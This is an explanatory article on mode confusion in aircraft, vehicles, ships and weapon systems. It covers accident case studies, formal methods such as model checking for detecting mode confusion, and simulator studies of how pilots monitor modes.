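# Mode Confusion in Aircraft and Weapon Systems, and Formal Methods for Detecting It

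## What a mode is and what it means to lose track of one

Mode confusion occurs when a person operating a machine believes it is in one mode when it is in another, or knows the mode but is wrong about what the machine will do in it. Researchers have studied it mostly in airliner cockpits, where it has contributed to fatal accidents, but it also occurs in medical pumps, cars, telephones and weapons. Psychologists described it first, and since the late 1990s computer scientists have also looked for it with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for describing a system exactly and then proving or refuting statements about the description.

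### The same button, a different result

Even a cordless phone can cause mode confusion, as the opening example of *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) shows. The user normally answers a call by pressing the receiver button, but if the phone rings while it is in its cradle, lifting the handset already opens the line. The user then presses the button out of habit and hangs up on the caller.

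A *mode* is a setting or internal state of a machine that determines how it behaves and what the operator's inputs do. The phone in this example has at least two modes, ringing and connected. The button press was a *mode error*, an action that would be right in the mode the user assumes (ringing) but is wrong in the active mode (connected). The user's mistaken belief about which mode the phone was in is *mode confusion*. Confusion can last a long time without causing an error, because many buttons do the same thing in both modes.

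The lost call resulted from the phone's design as well as the user's mistake. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the configuration and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on its configuration. A designer could prevent this particular error by making the phone ignore the button for a second after the user lifts the handset.

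Designers build modes mostly because machines have more functions than controls. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a universal remote control, which operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box with one set of buttons. Someone presses "VCR", starts a film, gets a phone call and presses "mute". Nothing happens, because "mute" is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The remote doesn't show which mode is active, so the user has to remember the last mode button pressed.

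*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's "manner of behavior" and notes that a complex system consists of components, each with its own modes. A component can be in only one of its modes at a time, so the status of the whole system is a vector, or list, with one entry per component. An operator who knows most of the entries can still be wrong about the one that matters.

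Engineers still argue about whether a mode is anything more than a state. On a mailing list for safety engineers in May 2026, Chambers (2026) argued in *The States and Modes debate* that the word "mode" should be banished. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, replied that modes are essential when talking about autopilots. Chambers answered that he was objecting to INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, which treats states and modes as different entities without saying how they differ, and not to pilots' everyday use of the word. Bredereke and Lankenau had already offered a definition that partly supports both sides. They look at the machine from outside, as its user must, and count two conditions as different states only if the machine might behave differently afterwards. Two states belong to different modes only if that difference matters for safety. On their robotic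 wheelchair, steering angles of 30 and 35 degrees are two states but one mode for the purpose of avoiding obstacles. So Chambers is right that modes have no special structure of their own. They are distinguished by a judgement about which differences matter, and somebody has to make that judgement before any analysis can start.

### Two ways of being wrong

A *mental model* is the operator's understanding of how the machine will respond, which may be inaccurate. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, cites the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run". People can manage with such models until the machine does something they did not expect.

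Andre and Degani describe one such occasion, which happened to Degani on a wet night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles an hour, so he set the cruise control to that speed. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal to coast down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and the car surged into an intersection that was, luckily, empty.

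Degani did not know which mode was active. The switches in that car sat in the same positions whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged and overridden by his foot on the accelerator. Even a driver with a perfect mental model of the system would have had to remember what he had done ten miles earlier to know whether lifting his foot would let the car slow down or let the cruise control take over again. The car lacked a *mode display*, meaning lights or text that show the operator which modes are active or armed.

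Suppose another driver has braked and is rolling at 25. She knows that the cruise control is on standby with 40 stored. She presses "resume", believing the car will hold 25, and it accelerates to 40. She identified the mode correctly but mispredicted its behaviour, so a dashboard light showing the mode would not help her. She needs a clearer explanation of what the button does, or a redesigned button.

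Degani and colleagues also distinguish misidentifying a mode from misjudging what it does, and they add a further difficulty, wrongly predicting the next mode change. This can happen with cruise control too. The return to automatic control at 40 was an *indirect mode transition*, a mode change that the operator did not directly command. A cruise control that waits for the speed to fall works much like an *armed mode*, which an operator selects in advance and which activates when some condition is met. Autopilots have many indirect mode transitions and armed modes.

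Bredereke and Lankenau sort mode confusions by three causes. The user may fail to observe something because it is out of sight or because their attention is elsewhere. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine. Or the user may have the right knowledge but, simplifying under pressure, leave out a detail that matters. For example, a driver who knows all about the stored speed may still, in the middle of a bend, assume that lifting their foot will slow the car. The researchers Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson had doubted that curing mode confusion would prevent many crashes, because they thought the underlying problem was a "knowledge gap" in which people do not perceive enough to follow the machine's mode in the first place. Bredereke and Lankenau include this in their first category, as a mode confusion with a psychological cause. It is still unclear from their reply whether better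 mode logic would help a crew that is too busy to look.

An *automation surprise* is any machine behaviour that the operator did not expect, whatever the cause, so the term covers more than mode confusion. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which surveyed 200 airline pilots, estimates that each pilot met a surprise about three times a year. Of the 180 who described their most recent one, 63 per cent named a system malfunction among its causes, 24 per cent a wrong manual input and 19 per cent a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. Because aircraft systems rarely fail, the study interprets many of the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings. That may well be right, but it is an inference that differs from what the pilots reported. Mode confusion also does not always lead to a surprise, since the operator may correct the mistaken belief before the machine does anything unexpected.

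### A light with two switches

To search for mode confusion by computer, an analyst first needs a description of the system that the computer can process. This is usually a *state machine*, which is a set of states and the events that move the system from one to another. Bolton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a light controlled by two switches, like those at the top and bottom of a staircase. Each switch is up or down, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. If both switches start down, a small table can describe the whole machine.

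| State | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Light | Flip switch 1 | Flip switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | down | down | off | go to B | go to C |
| B | up | down | on | go to A | go to D |
| C | down | up | on | go to D | go to A |
| D | up | up | off | go to C | go to B |

*Model checking* automatically searches all reachable states of such a model for violations of a stated property. The program starts at A and tries every event, which leads to B and C. From B it finds D, from C it finds D again, and from D it finds nothing new, so the search ends. Three two-valued items have eight possible combinations, but only these four states are reachable. For example, the light is never on when both switches are down.

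The simplest kind of property is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. "The light is on exactly when one switch is up" holds in all four states. "Whenever switch 1 is up, the light is on" holds in A, B and C but fails in D, so the program returns a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. Here, the sequence starts at A, and flipping switch 1 and then switch 2 leads to D. Other properties concern what can happen over time, such as "from every state there is some way to turn the light off". Analysts write these in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states.

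The failed property is also a plausible mental model. A person might use only switch 1 to control a cellar light that she cannot see from where she stands. For weeks "up" means "on", until somebody flips switch 2 and "up" starts to mean "off". The position of switch 2 is a mode of switch 1, and she has no display showing that another person has changed it. The counterexample shows how her mental model becomes wrong.

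In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposed a systematic way to find mode confusions. An analyst writes the machine as one state machine and the operator's mental model as another, and a computer runs them side by side, searching for any sequence of events after which they disagree. Rushby grants that test pilots in a simulator are more realistic than a mental model of a few lines, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. He argues for the simpler model from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where complete searches of simplified models have generally found more faults than partial tests of the real thing.

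### Why the search runs out of room

A complete search becomes harder as a model grows, because each added variable multiplies the number of possible states by the number of values it can take. Ten two-position switches give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty give 1,048,576. Adding an altitude in whole feet from 0 to 40,000 to the twenty switches gives about 42 billion. Bolton and colleagues call this growth, known as state explosion, one of the major challenges for model checking. Programs can handle larger models by storing many states in compressed form or skipping sequences that differ only in an irrelevant order, but the size of the model they can search is still limited.

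The other remedy is *abstraction*, which means using a smaller model that omits or simplifies details irrelevant to the property being checked. Rushby observes that a model for checking when an autopilot levels off needs to record only whether the aircraft is close to the chosen altitude, which reduces 40,001 values to two or three. His autopilot models had between 7 and 14 states, and each check took a quarter of a second or less on a 1990s computer.

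He also left out much of the physics, so his model aircraft could arrive at an altitude first and approach it afterwards. A model that allows impossible sequences like this still includes everything the real aircraft can do, so if no sequence in it violates an invariant, no real sequence does either. It also produces false alarms, which the analyst has to recognise and exclude. Leaving out something the machine can do is far worse, because the search then misses real faults without warning, and no amount of computing can make up for the error in the model.

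Another method is *theorem proving*, in which the analyst states axioms about the system and derives the desired property from them by logical steps, using a program that checks the steps and fills in routine ones. It can handle systems with infinitely many states because it does not check them one by one. In the practice reviewed by Bolton and colleagues, a highly trained person must guide the proof, and the method is less likely than model checking to reveal a problem that nobody anticipated.

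### When the mode decides who fires

A weapon's mode can determine whether a person, a headquarters or the machine holds *engagement authority*, the power to decide that the weapon fires at a target. Armed forces allocate this power with some care. U.S. Army doctrine on air and missile defence, for example, separates command of the units, which belongs to Army commanders, from control of their fires, which follows the joint force commander's directives and delegated authorities.

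A weapon system in *semi-automatic mode* fires only after a person authorises it to, while one in *automatic mode* fires unless a person stops it. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual for Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system, lists both as engagement modes, alongside a separate choice between automatic and manual identification of aircraft. A Patriot crew therefore has to keep track of at least two modes at once.

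An operator who sees an unidentified aircraft on the screen may wait for more information. In semi-automatic mode, waiting means holding fire. In automatic mode, the system can launch a missile while the operator waits. If the operator believes the system is in semi-automatic mode when it is in automatic, the error is doing nothing, and the decision to fire has passed from a person to software without anyone intending it. This differs in kind from an autopilot mode error because the mode determines whether the decision rests with a person or with software. It is not always graver, since an autopilot mode error can kill everyone on board. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a crew that wrongly believes the system is in automatic mode may wait while an incoming missile arrives.

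People routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Even when the terms are kept apart, a weapon's label is little guide to who holds the decision at a given moment if the crew can switch the weapon from semi-automatic to automatic by changing a setting. We need to know whether the weapon can ever be in automatic mode when the person with engagement authority has not put it there, which is a question about its reachable states.

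## How automation changes mode without the crew expecting it

A machine can enter a mode that nobody chose or that the crew selected without realising it. In 1997 the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson and four colleagues drew on Nadine Sarter and David Woods's studies of airline pilots to list six design features that make these mode changes more likely. An engineer can look for these features in a specification before the machine is built. The table pairs each feature with an accident it contributed to.

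| Feature | What it means | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One control or display can mean two things | Air Inter 148, 1992 |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The same action has different results, or similar situations call for different actions | Predator B drone at Nogales, 2006 |
| Indirect mode transition | The mode changes without a command from the operator | F-35A fighter at Eielson, 2025 |
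| Unintended side effect | A command also changes something the operator did not mean to change | Asiana 214, 2013 |
| Limit on operator authority | The machine blocks or counteracts what the operator does | China Airlines 140, 1994 |
| Poor feedback | The operator cannot easily see the mode or its effects | Destroyer USS John S. McCain, 2017 |

Most of these accidents would fit in more than one row. We also can't estimate from them how often each feature causes trouble, because investigators rarely report on flights where the pilot noticed the wrong mode and corrected it.

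### One control with two meanings

The autopilot panel of the Airbus A320 has a single knob for setting a descent. The knob sets an angle in degrees in flight path angle mode and a rate in feet per minute in vertical speed mode. A push-button switches between the two modes. It also switches the horizontal reference, pairing vertical speed with a compass heading and flight path angle with a track over the ground. In 1992 the small window above the knob showed two digits in either mode. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

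On the night of 20 January 1992, the captain of Air Inter Flight 148 briefed a 3.3-degree descent into Strasbourg. He had been using heading mode to follow the controller's turns, which would have left the descent knob in vertical speed mode. Most likely, he dialled in 33 without first pressing the button that switched the knob to degrees. The French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) gives the descent rate as 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and states that the reference was almost certainly heading and vertical speed, unchanged since the final turn. About 45 seconds after leaving 5,000 feet, the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. At the intended rate it would have lost only about 600 feet in that time. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board.

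Investigators never proved the slip. They could not rule out a failed push-button, or a fault that corrupted the number on its way from the window to the autopilot. Such a corruption fault turned up in an A320 panel eight months later. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) nevertheless treats that explanation as very unlikely and confusion between the two modes as probable.

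The pilots should have been able to recover from even a mistake of this size, because the window showed which mode was active and the main flight display showed the descent rate. But they had never flown together, had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, and hardly spoke to each other. They left out required callouts and concentrated on lining up with the runway. The commission put part of the blame on the displays. The navigation screen showed the aircraft's horizontal position on a map but had no equivalent picture of its height above the terrain, and the modes appeared as small letters and numbers that a pilot had to look at directly and then decode. Air Inter had also not fitted the A320 with a ground proximity warning system, because it had found in trials during the 1970s that early versions gave too many false alarms.

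Airbus later changed the window so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". That makes the two numbers hard to confuse, although the knob still has two functions.

The Predator B, a large surveillance drone, had a similar problem with a lever. Its ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and the crew could switch the flying to either one. The lever controlled the engine's fuel valve and the propeller on a console in the flying role, and the camera's iris on a console in the camera role. Its middle position held the iris at its current setting in the camera role but closed the fuel valve in the flying role.

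On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection drone was flying near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. The pilot moved control to the other console, where the lever was still in a position used for the camera. His checklist told him to match the levers first, but he was in a hurry and skipped it. The transfer shut down the engine. He saw the drone losing height but did not know why, and it crashed without hurting anyone on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the missed checklist and also cited repeated console freezes that nobody had fixed and weak oversight by Customs and Border Protection.

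In this case the lever never moved, but its function changed, and a position that had been harmless for hours became a command to cut the fuel. As with the cruise control switches in Degani's car, the lever's position did not show its current function.

Automation can also be inconsistent in what it requires of the crew. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues describe an example from a flight management system, the computer that follows a planned route and descent. In their model, a descending aircraft that is more than five knots too fast triggers the message "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. If it is more than five knots too slow, the message "REDUCE DRAG" appears, but the pilot need not do anything, because the computer adds thrust once the speed is ten knots low. A pilot who has learned from the second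 message that the computer corrects speed errors may wait for it to slow the aircraft, which it will not do.

### Modes that change by themselves

Pilots rely on some automatic mode changes all the time. A pilot told to climb to 5,000 feet could level off by hand, but it is easier to tell the autopilot in advance where to stop. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) describes how the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner does this. Its *pitch mode* determines how the aircraft climbs or holds its height. Separately, the pilot can arm altitude capture to stop the climb at a set altitude.

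| Event | Pitch mode afterwards | Altitude capture |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dials 5,000 feet and selects a rate of climb | Vertical speed | Armed |
| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Levelling off | No longer armed |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Altitude hold | Not armed |

The last two rows list indirect mode transitions, which the autopilot makes when the altitude meets a condition stored in its logic. The display does show the change in the second row. "ALT" disappears from the armed-mode window, and the name of the levelling mode appears in the pitch-mode window.

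The second row is dangerous because the autopilot has disarmed the limit before the aircraft has reached it. If the pilot selects a new rate of climb during those few seconds, the autopilot leaves the levelling mode and no longer stops the climb at 5,000 feet. A crew in a NASA simulator climbed through its assigned altitude in this way. A crew that has armed a mode therefore has to keep in mind anything that might cancel it.

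An indirect transition can also begin with a condition that the crew did not set. In one example from Rodriguez and colleagues' model, an aircraft is descending along a computed path towards an altitude below which a speed limit applies. If it is 750 feet above that altitude and still going faster than the limit, the computer switches to an overspeed mode, replaces the target altitude with the altitude where the limit begins, and levels the aircraft off. The descent resumes when the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit.

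The pilot sees the message "SPD LIMIT EXCEED" appear on a keypad screen and later disappear. The main mode display never changes, so the pilot cannot tell from it why a descending aircraft has stopped descending. The researchers suggested adding "stop descent" and "begin descent" alerts, which would notify the crew of the indirect transition without removing it. They based the model on the MD-11 airliner but did not have its real design, so they invented many of the details, and the example is not evidence of how that aircraft behaves. They left it to human-factors specialists to judge whether any particular transition was dangerous, which seems right, since most pilots would not want to confirm every level-off by hand.

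The same paper compares the system's specification with what a reader of a pilot's manual would expect. The two differ on what triggers the change from cruise to early descent, and the specification contains control modes that no display shows. Pilots don't need to know every internal mode, but a crew that has read the manual carefully can still be wrong about a transition if the manual describes a simpler system than the one on the aircraft.

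On 28 January 2025, an indirect transition left an F-35A fighter uncontrollable near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Like many aircraft, the F-35 uses one set of flight control rules in the air and another on the ground. Weight-on-wheels sensors on the landing gear determine which set applies. Normally the gear struts are compressed on the ground and extended in flight, so the sensors correctly indicate whether the aircraft is flying.

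After take-off, the nose gear did not retract properly and then came down with its wheel turned to one side. The pilot spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and then touched the runway twice to try to straighten the wheel. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in the struts and frozen. After the second touch, ice kept the main struts from extending fully, and the sensors indicated that the jet was on the ground, so the software switched to ground mode in flight. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft and ejected safely.

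The transition itself was faulty because it depended on an indirect sign of being on the ground, and ice could produce that sign in the air. The pilot did not give a wrong command or misread a display. The Air Force's investigators also criticised the handling of hydraulic fluid at the base and the decisions made on the conference call. Lockheed Martin had warned in a maintenance newsletter the year before that extreme cold could affect these sensors. The investigators concluded that if the people on the call had consulted the newsletter, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. Knowledge of the mode logic could therefore have helped, but mainly as a reason not to go back into the air.

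### Commands with side effects

A pilot can also change the mode directly while trying to do something else. Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected "flight level change", a mode in which the autopilot climbs or descends to a preset altitude. The aircraft was already below the preset altitude of 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

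Pulling back the levers stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle, the system that adjusts engine power to maintain speed, into HOLD. In this mode, the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. The pilot then lowered the nose. According to the NTSB, none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the new mode. The engines stayed at idle, and the aircraft slowed and descended until it was too low and slow to recover. It hit a seawall at the edge of the airport. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) lists three dead and 49 seriously injured among the 307 people on board.

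The crew had two chances to catch the change. The pilot flying did not call out his selection of flight level change, as the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, point out. The other pilot was busy with the flaps and most likely missed the selection because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend them further, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation trade magazine article.

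The second chance to restore automatic speed control was an accidental effect of the flight director switches. Each pilot had a flight director, a set of guidance marks on the display, with its own switch. Having both off at the same time would have taken the autothrottle out of HOLD and made it control speed again. AIN reports that Asiana's procedures for visual approaches required this, but that the crew never had both off at once. Because the switches' main purpose was to remove guidance marks from the display, a pilot could follow or break the procedure without knowing that it affected the engines.

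The 777's autothrottle normally activates if the speed falls too low, even when it is not controlling speed, but it does not do so in HOLD. A pilot who knew about the normal protection had good reason to expect it in HOLD too, so this is also a case of inconsistent behaviour. The NTSB concluded that the pilots had mismanaged the approach. The Associated Press' *Pilot mismanagement cause of Flight 214 crash* (2014) reported that the board also took the unusual step of faulting the autothrottle's complexity and Boeing documents that did not make clear when it stops maintaining speed. These findings are compatible, because an attentive crew would have watched the airspeed in any mode, but a simpler autothrottle would have been less likely to leave an inattentive crew without power.

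### When the machine works against the pilot

China Airlines Flight 140 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994 when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. A go-around is an abandoned landing, and in go-around mode the Airbus A300 adds power and aims to climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but the crew did not manage to, and they then switched on the autopilot while go-around mode was still active.

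The first officer was now pushing the control column forward, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to bring the nose down. The autopilot was moving the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of them, to bring the nose up. In this mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot. The harder the first officer pushed to stay on the approach, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser to compensate. For a while the two forces roughly cancelled, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far out of balance it had become.

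The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but by then the stabiliser was close to its nose-up limit. As the aircraft slowed, the automatic stall protection added full power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around after all. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

This is a limit on operator authority, one of the items in Leveson's list. Such limits are often useful because they can keep a pilot from overstressing an aircraft or disconnecting the autopilot with an accidental bump. At Nagoya the limit was dangerous because the crew either did not know or did not remember that it applied in go-around mode. The column felt heavy to them but still worked. In an ordinary mode error, the wrong result would have alerted them to the problem, but here their own effort on the column concealed it.

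Airbus already knew of the problem. In February 1991, an A310 with a similar autopilot, flown by the German airline Interflug, had stalled four times over Moscow as the pilots' inputs conflicted with the autopilot's. The crew regained control and landed. Airbus later offered operators a modification that would make the A300's autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the column during a go-around. China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft that crashed. Japanese investigators listed this among the causes, along with the crew's poor understanding of the autopilot and the captain's delay in taking over.

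### Mistaking a mode for a breakdown

The destroyer USS John S. McCain had touch-screen controls on its bridge that let the crew transfer control of steering and propulsion between stations. Early on 21 August 2017, in the busy approaches to Singapore, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to transfer only the throttles to a neighbouring station, but control of the steering moved as well during the transfer.

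The ship was using a backup steering mode in which one station could take control without confirmation from the other. The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported that he had lost steering. The steering still worked, but control was at the next station, where nobody was using it. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to stay on course, so when it returned to the centre, the ship began to drift left.

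The crew then tried to slow down, but the sailor at the new station reduced power only on the left side. The control system could link the two propellers' throttles so that they moved together, and at that station they were not linked. The right propeller kept driving the ship to the left, into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision. A sailor using mechanical throttles can feel whether one lever or two are moving, but here he had to read it from the screen, and nobody on the bridge did so in time.

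The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures. It named the backup mode as a contributing factor because that mode allowed one station to take over steering unilaterally and by accident. The training and design failures are hard to separate. The screens showed which station had control, but this helped only someone who knew that a sudden loss of steering might mean control had moved to another station.

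The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, published in 2025, describes a similar misdiagnosis with a different cause. On 5 October 2024, the navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping the seabed near a reef in Samoa. It had azimuth thrusters, which are propellers in pods that swivel to push the ship in any direction. An officer could direct them by hand or leave them to the autopilot. The crew had taken the ship out of autopilot for the two previous turns but didn't before the third, and the ship continued towards the reef on a heading of 340 degrees. The inquiry reconstructed the times below from the bridge recorder.

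| Time | What the crew did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Engaged the autopilot | Held 340 degrees |
| 18:14:47 | Ordered the thrusters to turn right | Thrusters did not follow |
| 18:15:53 | Increased the angle to 90 degrees and power to about 75 per cent | No turn |
| 18:16:43 | Ordered the thrusters astern at 80 per cent power | Thrusters did not take up the ordered angle |
| 18:17:00 | Increased power to 100 per cent | Thrusters still pushed ahead |
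| 18:17:59 | | Hit the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Disengaged the autopilot | Crew regained full control |

An *inhibited input* is a control action that has no effect in the current mode, like pressing most of the buttons on a video recorder while it is recording. It is close to a limit on authority, one of Leveson's six features, but isn't on the list itself. On the Manawanui, the order to change direction seems to have been inhibited while the order to increase power was not. The ship was making about six knots when it reached the point where it should have turned. The officer believed that he was braking at full power, but each attempt to stop made the ship go faster towards the reef, which is worse than a control that does nothing.

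The head of the navy said the crew took the problem for a failure of the thruster controls, according to the German broadcaster DW. That was a reasonable guess for someone who saw the ship not responding to a full astern order. The court used a pattern in the recording to work out the mode. In autopilot, the left thruster stayed aligned with the ship while the right one steered. But the officer would have had to notice that pattern while approaching a reef, and nobody on the bridge connected it with the autopilot until almost ten minutes after the grounding. The ship caught fire and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived.

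The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) attributed the grounding directly to human error and found no evidence of a steering or power failure. It also lists twelve further factors, including haste, poor supervision and missing procedures. Neither the captain nor the officer supervising the survey held the required qualification for that ship. A crew's mental model depends partly on decisions about training and staffing made long before a watch begins. For this reason, *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a hazard analysis method to search for mode confusion in a system that includes the organisation as well as the people and software at the controls.

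The crew could have saved the ship without identifying the mode. The navy's drill for a thruster failure begins by taking the ship out of autopilot, so they would have regained control of the steering if they had followed the drill for the failure they thought they had.

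## What experiments show about pilots' knowledge and monitoring of modes

Accident reports show that crews can lose track of a mode, but not how many other crews would have done the same. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to find out by questioning pilots, putting them in awkward situations in simulators and recording where they look.

### What pilots knew in the 1990s

Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987. About 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed up by asking 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe their surprises in detail. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. They sent in 28 reports about mode changes that no pilot had commanded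 and 38 about the logic of vertical navigation, in which the flight management system computes and follows a whole climb or descent. Pilots with surprises to report were probably the most likely to reply, so the survey is more reliable on the kinds of surprise than on how often they occur.

Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their conversion course. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. During quiet stretches the experimenters asked what the automation was doing, what it would do next and how the pilot would handle various events.

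Most of the pilots managed routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but they did much worse on questions like these.

| Question or task | Pilots who answered correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name the two main thrust modes that the display shows during the take-off run | 5 |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
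| Give all three ways of leaving approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 |
| Explain how the system holds its target speed in one type of computed descent | 9 |

The take-off question was about a mode that lasts only a few seconds. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power. The levers may move forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle. Sixteen pilots said they would close the throttles, select reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention the autothrottle. Some could describe its modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Sarter and Woods call this *inert knowledge*.

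Knowing how to leave approach mode could matter even more in flight, because if a controller tells the crew to turn at once to avoid another aircraft, they have no time to try one button after another. Seven pilots knew no way to leave the mode, and another seven gave at least one method that works and at least one that does not.

These figures are not error rates for real flights. The pilots described an aborted take-off rather than performing one, and some later insisted that they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. Questioning also biases the results in the other direction, because it alerts pilots that a mode matters, and nobody asks such questions in flight. The pilots also flew without a regular colleague who might have caught the mistake, unlike those in a NASA simulator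 study of 22 full crews.

Many of the pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." This is a reason to distrust surveys such as Wiener's, since pilots cannot report a misunderstanding they have not discovered.

Sarter and Woods drew a broader lesson in a 1995 paper on *mode awareness*, which they define as the ability to track and anticipate what automation does. Psychologists had first studied mode errors on word processors and similar devices, where nothing goes wrong until the user presses a key. An autopilot can change mode by itself and then fly for a long time without any input from the pilot, so a pilot can also make a mode error by failing to step in. To prevent that, the pilot has to know which change is coming and look at the display at the right moment.

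### Looking without understanding

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well pilots monitor modes. Mumaw (2000) described the set-up in *What's it doing now?*, a talk he gave while working for Boeing. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with real checklists and a series of planned complications, while a camera system recorded their eye movements. Afterwards, the pilots took a test on how the modes work.

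Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the mode display show a mode that was wrong for the situation. According to Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each false mode. Only one pilot noticed that a mode was wrong, on one of the three occasions.

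That test was hard, and perhaps unfair, because the aircraft went on flying normally, so a pilot who judged the automation by the aircraft's height and speed had no reason to worry. Another event in the same flight did have consequences. The pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, and the system then switched to a vertical navigation mode that holds altitude and does not begin the planned descent unless the pilot takes an extra step. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode's name on the display and did nothing. Many were then surprised when the aircraft stayed level.

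On average, the pilots spent 2.5 per cent of the time looking at the mode display. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, though people often cite it as such. It amounts to 90 seconds an hour, or more than 200 glances at an average of 0.4 seconds each. Pilots need to look at the mode display mainly when it changes, so a better measure is whether they look at it after a change.

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker measured whether and how quickly pilots checked mode changes in a 2006 study that Sarter also reviews. They recorded 418 mode changes, of which the pilots had commanded 247 and the automation had made 171. Pilots checked 47 per cent of the changes within ten seconds and another 13 per cent within twenty. They never looked at the remaining 40 per cent. Their checking did not differ significantly between changes that pilots had commanded and changes that the automation had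 made.

When researchers interrupted five 777 pilots during simulated flights, the pilots recalled their altitude and speed accurately and knew that some mode was active, but often could not say which. In a NASA study of ten crews flying approaches, at least one of the two pilots looked at the mode display for about 12 per cent of the flight. That is far more than 2.5 per cent, probably because the figure combines two people and covers a phase in which modes change often.

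A second pilot improves monitoring less than one might hope. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eye movements of Boeing 737 crews and warned that the monitoring pilot may miss the same things as the flying pilot. Sarter's review also describes the two pilots' scanning during approaches as nearly identical.

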